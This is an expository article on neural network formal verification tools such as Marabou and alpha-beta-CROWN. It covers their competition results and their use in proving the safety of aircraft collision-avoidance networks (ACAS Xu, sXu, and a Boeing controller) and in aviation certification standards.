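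Certificates leave two gaps. In 2024 a precise, formally verified checker was still under development, so users had to trust the existing one. A certificate also assumes that the network is computed with exact arithmetic, while a computer on an aircraft would round its results at every layer. Even if the proof is correct, this rounding could change an advisory when two scores are almost equal.

### Smaller proofs and reused conflicts

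Proofs grow with the number of case splits and can take up a lot of memory. Producing them also requires turning off some of the solver's optimizations, such as parallel search. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes verifying a smaller network instead. A tool called CORA removes nodes whose outputs lie in similar ranges and replaces their contribution to the next layer with an interval containing every possible value of that contribution.

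The full proof then combines a proof that the property holds for the smaller network with a proof that the smaller network's possible outputs include all those of the original. If the smaller network violates the property but the original does not, the method restores some detail and tries again. Elboher and colleagues expect much shorter proofs, but their paper is a work in progress and has no measurements yet.

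Katz's group has also worked on avoiding repeated searches. Finding the smallest change that makes a network misclassify an input, as in the 2017 study, takes a series of nearly identical queries, and Marabou used to start each one from scratch. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) made it store conflicts, which are combinations of ReLU states it has proved impossible. If no image within 0.1 of the original can make one ReLU active and another inactive, then no image within 0.05 can either, so the solver can skip that combination in the smaller search. The reverse does not hold, so Marabou can reuse conflicts only in narrower queries. In tests on three kinds of task, reuse made Marabou up to 1.9 times faster.

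### Competition from GPU-based verifiers

Researchers have compared verifiers every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). The organizers run all the tools on cloud computers of equal cost. In the recent rules, a correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. Marabou came second in 2023 and had the best result of any tool that ran only on ordinary processors (CPUs). In 2024 it came third of eight, with 751 points to the winner's 1,200. The organizers later revised the 2024 results because they had penalized two other tools for formatting errors.

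Marabou is not among the seven tools ranked in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) or the 13 in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Recent competition results therefore don't show how far behind the leaders it is.

Alpha-beta-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois, won in 2024, 2025 and 2026. It calculates slanted bounds like those in the example above, adjusts their slopes to make them as tight as possible, and splits ReLUs when the bounds are not enough. These calculations run efficiently on graphics processors (GPUs), which can work on many branches at once. Marabou's more elaborate procedure for each branch runs on CPUs, and in 2024 its developers still listed GPU support as future work.

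Barrett, Katz and Wu have also worked with Huan Zhang, who leads the alpha-beta-CROWN team, on *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). Near the start of a search, their method tries splits on a few promising ReLUs, two levels deep, before choosing one. In Marabou, it scores splits higher when they settle many other ReLUs in both branches. A split that settles five in each branch scores about 2.3, while one that settles nine in one branch and one in the other scores about 0.8. The method sped up both tools and let them solve up to 57 percent more queries.

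The ACAS Xu networks are still a standard test, but no longer a hard one for the best tools. In 2026 three tools, all using GPUs, solved all 186 queries with a limit of 116 seconds for each, so each tool took at most six hours in total. Even SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that tries an attack and then calculates bounds without case splits, solved about half of the 186. In 2017 Reluplex took about 244 hours for the queries it completed and timed out on five.

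Much larger networks are now within reach, but size is not a reliable guide to difficulty:

| 2026 benchmark | Parameters per network | Queries | Solved by alpha-beta-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| Power grid control | 4,000 to 680,000 | 69 | 68 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 160 |
| TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 200 | 177 |
| VGG-16 images | 138 million | 18 | 18 |

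The largest network, VGG-16, has about 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, yet alpha-beta-CROWN solved every query about it. Those queries cover only small changes to particular images, some to a single pixel. The networks in the benchmark designed to test transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters.

Vibecheck came second in 2026. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It solved 3,108 of the 3,373 main queries and received no penalties for incorrect answers. Alpha-beta-CROWN solved 3,164 and received one penalty, on a test with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Another test of the tools' correctness turns logic puzzles with known answers into networks, using gadgets adapted from the NP-completeness proof in the Reluplex paper.

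Such tests can expose a faulty verifier, but they cannot show that a particular UNSAT answer is right. This limitation matters more as AI writes more of the verifiers, since their users may not have read the code closely. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal is to require every tool in the competition to supply proofs of its UNSAT answers.

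## The effect on aviation certification, 2016 to 2026

The 2017 proofs did not establish closed-loop safety. In flight, the system gives a new advisory every second, and each turn changes the inputs the network uses to calculate the next advisory. A proof of closed-loop safety has to cover this feedback over the whole encounter.

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, called properties of the 2017 kind "only sanity checks", because they do not guarantee safety over time. For example, if an intruder approaches head-on, a strong left or right turn would avoid it, as long as the aircraft keeps turning the same way. A network that always advises one or the other satisfies the property "never clear of conflict". But if it advises left in one second and right in the next, the two 3-degree turns cancel out and the aircraft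 continues roughly straight toward the intruder.

### A safety condition for each advisory

One approach is to find a condition on single advisories that is strong enough to keep the aircraft apart for the whole encounter. Reluplex can then check it like any other property. In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019), Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues used a condition that Jeannin and others had developed for score tables. An advisory is "safeable" if, after the aircraft has followed it for one second, a strong climb or descent can still prevent a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. If a safeable advisory is available at the start of an encounter, and the network always gives one when one is available, the aircraft never come that close.

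The team tested this on VerticalCAS, a simplified open-source system they built. It advises climbs and descents using nine networks with 270 ReLUs each. Reluplex accepts only linear constraints, so the team replaced the curved paths of accelerating aircraft with line segments, placed so that the search covered slightly too much rather than too little.

Reluplex answered 42,032 queries in 11 hours and found violations in 3,957 of them, about 9 percent. In about two-thirds of these, the network advised "clear of conflict" when it should have advised a maneuver. In a follow-up test, using finer line segments in the approximation did not change the number of violations, so the approximation probably did not cause the violations.

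Some violations were real faults, such as a "clear of conflict" advisory just before a collision. Others arose because the condition was too strict. In places, the region where climbing is unsafe touches the region where descending is unsafe at a single point. The condition required the network to switch advisories at exactly that point, but a trained network will always be slightly off. Julian and colleagues proposed a looser condition that leaves out the small areas where only one advisory is safeable.

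### Following every possible encounter

Julian and Kochenderfer then tried a different method, called reachability analysis:

1. Divide all possible situations into small cells, and use a verifier to find every advisory that the network could give somewhere in each cell.
2. Start with every cell in which an encounter could begin, such as those at the edge of sensor range.
3. Calculate which cells the aircraft could reach one second later under any of those advisories.
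4. Repeat until the reachable cells include a near mid-air collision, or until the set of reachable cells stops changing.

If the set stops changing without including a collision, the system is safe for encounters of any length. The method is conservative because it treats any advisory possible somewhere in a cell as possible everywhere in it. A proof of safety is therefore reliable, but a collision that the method marks as reachable may be impossible in reality.

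They chose ReluVal as the verifier, a tool built by another research group and especially fast on small regions. Verifying their horizontal system, modeled on an early ACAS Xu, required 14.8 billion queries over 74.1 million cells and took 227 processor-hours. They proved that the aircraft would stay at least 1,046 feet apart.

This proof assumed that both aircraft flew at fixed speeds, that the intruder never turned, and that the other aircraft turned at exactly the modeled rate. If the turn rates were allowed to vary even slightly, a collision became reachable. With networks retrained to alert more often, the proof held despite turn-rate errors of 0.2 degrees per second. The method could not prove safety when the two aircraft were equally fast. Julian and Kochenderfer noted that an intruder at least as fast and maneuverable as the other aircraft can chase it.

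They also ran a closed-loop analysis of their vertical system with a pilot who takes three seconds to respond. The network kept reversing its advice while the pilot was still following older advisories, and collisions became reachable. With a rule against reversing more than once, they could again prove that collisions were unreachable. Checks of single advisories would have missed the fault.

### Small unmanned aircraft

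In 2020, Barrett and Kochenderfer worked with researchers at General Electric to study ACAS sXu, the version for small drones. In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, Irfan, Julian and colleagues trained 50 networks on an early ACAS sXu table, reducing it from about 2 gigabytes to 792 kilobytes.

They first used Marabou to check local robustness. They grouped neighboring table points with the same advisory into boxes and measured how much of each box lay in regions where the network always gave the correct advisory. They sampled about 1 percent of the boxes for 45 of the networks. The median network was robust in 99.66 percent of the volume tested, but the worst was robust in only 67 percent.

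They then applied the reachability method, again with ReluVal and fixed speeds. A coarse grid gave no clear answer, but a finer one of 34.6 million cells proved that the aircraft would stay at least 1,000 feet apart. They ran the same analysis on the original table:

| Permitted error in turn rate | Guaranteed separation, networks | Guaranteed separation, table |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 feet | 781 feet |
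| 0.1 degrees per second | 819 feet | 410 feet |
| 0.2 degrees per second | 475 feet | 280 feet |

Anything below 500 feet counts as a failure to prove safety. The networks did better than the table in all three cases, so a network that disagrees with the table is not necessarily dangerous. But an error of 0.2 degrees per second, which is small for a real aircraft, made both proofs fail.

Other groups had mixed results. In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, Genin, Papusha and colleagues tested a tiny network against an intruder that was trying to hit the aircraft it controlled. They proved the network safe in only 21,400 of the 185,000 cells where the choice of action was critical, and found counterexamples in most of the others. *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance* (2023) reports a better result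 for five of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, with both aircraft at the same altitude. Two tools proved the aircraft safe in every scenario the researchers proposed, but those scenarios did not cover all possible encounters.

### A network that flew

Marabou also found faults in a Boeing neural network that its developers had already flight-tested in a controlled experiment with two small airplanes. The network learned by trial and error in a simulator, a method called reinforcement learning, so there was no score table to compare it with. Cofer (2023), who works at Collins Aerospace, a large avionics manufacturer, presented an analysis of the network in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*. He did the analysis with Cong Liu and Denis Osipychev.

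The network was supposed to keep the two aircraft at least 2,000 meters apart. The three researchers checked whether its next turn would reduce the distance when they were exactly 2,000 meters apart, rather than following whole encounters. For an intruder on the right flying at the same speed, the distance shrinks if the network's aircraft turns right by more than the difference between the two headings. This condition is linear, so Marabou can check it. The network can turn the aircraft by at most 3 degrees in a second, so they considered only heading differences of less than 3 degrees, where a better turn would have prevented the violation.

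Marabou found violations at every intruder angle the researchers sampled. It also found a case where a small change to the inputs switched the network's output from a strong left turn to a right turn. In five of six typical encounters, the network could act in a way the researchers considered wrong. They concluded that the training simulations had rarely included such situations. The flight test had not revealed these faults, although a violation of the 2,000-meter limit is far from a collision.

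In 2024, Barrett and Katz worked on how to train learning-based aerospace controllers so that verifiers can prove them safe more easily.

### ACAS Xu kept its tables

The neural networks did not enter the ACAS Xu standard, which the US standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE published in December 2020 as DO-386 and ED-275 respectively. The scope statement in EUROCAE's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu)* (2020) refers to the optimization of "the lookup tables". *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, by Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), still described the ACAS X logic as a numeric table and neural compression as something researchers had "explored". Kochenderfer co-wrote this review; its lead author is Sydney Katz of Stanford, not Guy Katz.

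None of these documents explains why the tables stayed. One likely reason is that in 2020 there was no accepted way to certify a neural network for this role. According to Sydney Katz and colleagues, tables are also practical because manufacturers can use the supplied table without translating complex rules into code, and can update the system by loading a new one.

The lookup-table version of ACAS sXu had flown by 2020, when Irfan and colleagues wrote that there were plans to fly the neural network version too. No published report appears to describe such a flight. The networks have so far affected verification research more than aircraft, and Sydney Katz and colleagues call the early work on them "a catalyst" for the field.

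### A network with a table as backup

In 2021, a group in Toulouse proposed a hybrid design that treats the standard's table as the specification and uses the networks only where they meet it. The design divides the input space into boxes whose corners are neighboring points in the table. A network passes in a box if every advisory it can give there also appears at one of the corners. Where the network fails, the aircraft uses that part of the table instead.

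The group fixed both aircraft's speeds and assumed equal altitude, which left 304,000 boxes to check. They first ran DeepPoly, a fast tool that proves most of the easy boxes but cannot settle the difficult ones, and then used Reluplex and Planet on the rest. DeepPoly took about 15 minutes, and the two slower tools took 48 to 63 hours. The stored pieces of the table used much less memory than the networks did.

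If all inputs varied, the number of boxes would rise to almost 37 billion. The group argued that the speeds they chose represent the worst case most of the time, but a certification authority would presumably want proof for the other speeds too. Pagetti (2023) listed the hybrid design and formal verification as ongoing work in Toulouse.

The design makes certification easier because the authorities have already accepted the table. But it also carries over any weaknesses in the table, and it replaces the network's advice even where that advice is better.

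### What regulators and standards bodies ask for

Under existing rules for aircraft software, developers link each piece of code to a requirement and show that their tests have run all of the code, which helps expose unintended functions. Cofer explained that this fails for neural networks because a few tests can easily run all of a network's code, and no individual weight corresponds to a requirement. Developers need another way to show that training has not introduced unintended behavior, and formal verification is one candidate.

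The industry's view of formal methods for verifying neural networks changed within a few years. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) said that developers could not yet rely on them. It proposed monitoring the network in flight and switching to a simpler system if the network misbehaved. By 2023, Cofer's list of methods for trustworthy machine learning included the verification tools Marabou and alpha-beta-CROWN, alongside such monitors.

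In April 2023, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins published a joint report on formal methods for machine learning, known as ForMuLA. According to Cofer, Collins proposed formal methods to meet several key certification objectives. The report's example was a network that estimates the remaining useful life of equipment, and the team checked properties such as stability and robustness. The same network became a benchmark in VNN-COMP, which connects the report to the research field that Reluplex helped create, though not to ACAS Xu.

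Much of EASA's approach has a separate origin. The agency developed its concept of "learning assurance", a controlled process for preparing data and for training and checking a network, partly through projects with the Swiss company Daedalean. EASA says the second project, in 2021, also examined how to preserve a network's performance guarantees when it is moved from the development computer to the aircraft. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that by September 2026 EASA was moving toward specific requirements for each area of aviation.

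The FAA was more directly connected to the Stanford work, which it helped fund. It published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024, and NASA (2024) reported working with the FAA on a draft AI standard.

The main international effort is a standard called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE set up a joint committee for it in 2019. Cofer's outline of the 2023 draft required developers to check three things in a trained network:

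- **Generalization:** it behaves properly on inputs between its training points.
- **Stability:** small changes to an input do not cause large changes in the output.
- **Robustness:** it behaves properly near the limits of its intended operating conditions.

Stability is close to the local robustness that Reluplex and Marabou check. But formal methods were only one of three ways Cofer listed to rule out unintended behavior in small networks, along with traditional mathematical reasoning and extremely dense training or test data.

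ACAS Xu has served as an example for this standard. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (2022) draws on the committee's work and applies its proposed form of safety argument to ACAS Xu. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) presents a framework that follows EASA's guidelines and uses a collision avoidance system with neural compression as its test case. These examples show that the Stanford group's application became a common reference point, but not that Reluplex or Marabou determined what the rules require.

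The standard is also late. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish it in June 2026, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. But EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published in June 2026, still listed the standard as under development, and EUROCAE's committee page, *WG-114*, gives a target date of December 31, 2026.

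### Objections to the approach

The usefulness of a proof depends on the property it establishes, and people have to choose that property. The Toulouse group objected that the ten properties of 2017 had no explicit link to the ACAS Xu standard and were not enough for certification. The group used the table as the specification instead, while reachability analysis starts from the definition of a near mid-air collision. Both approaches have a firmer basis than a list of plausible expectations, but a table is available only when engineers have already solved the problem another way. For Boeing's network, the researchers had to decide what the aircraft should do in each of the six encounters.

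ACAS Xu may also be too easy a test. Its networks are small, have five inputs, and do a job that a table can already do. Cofer acknowledged that machine learning is unnecessary there and only saves memory or computing time. He saw this simplicity as an advantage because it might let engineers show that a network has no unintended functions. He thought networks with a few well-defined inputs could eventually qualify for even the most safety-critical uses. The full problem is also harder than the networks' size suggests. In *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, Sheikhi and Bak (2023) noted that researchers usually test the networks without modeling the aircraft's motion, and proposed a benchmark that includes it.

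Camera-based systems are a more serious problem. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025), in *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, gave perception in poor visibility as an example of a task that conventional engineering cannot readily solve. Camera-based systems need neural networks the most, but Cofer judged them the hardest to verify because the networks are huge and, as Kuper had also noted, their requirements are hard to write down.

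Katz's group has taken on part of this problem in veriFIRE, a project with industry to verify an airborne system that detects wildfires. Cofer suggested describing the scenes a camera might capture instead of the individual pixels, and using those descriptions to judge whether the training data is complete. That could improve testing, but it would not provide the kind of guarantee Reluplex gave for ACAS Xu. In 2023, he expected complex vision networks to remain a challenge wherever aviation requires the highest levels of assurance.
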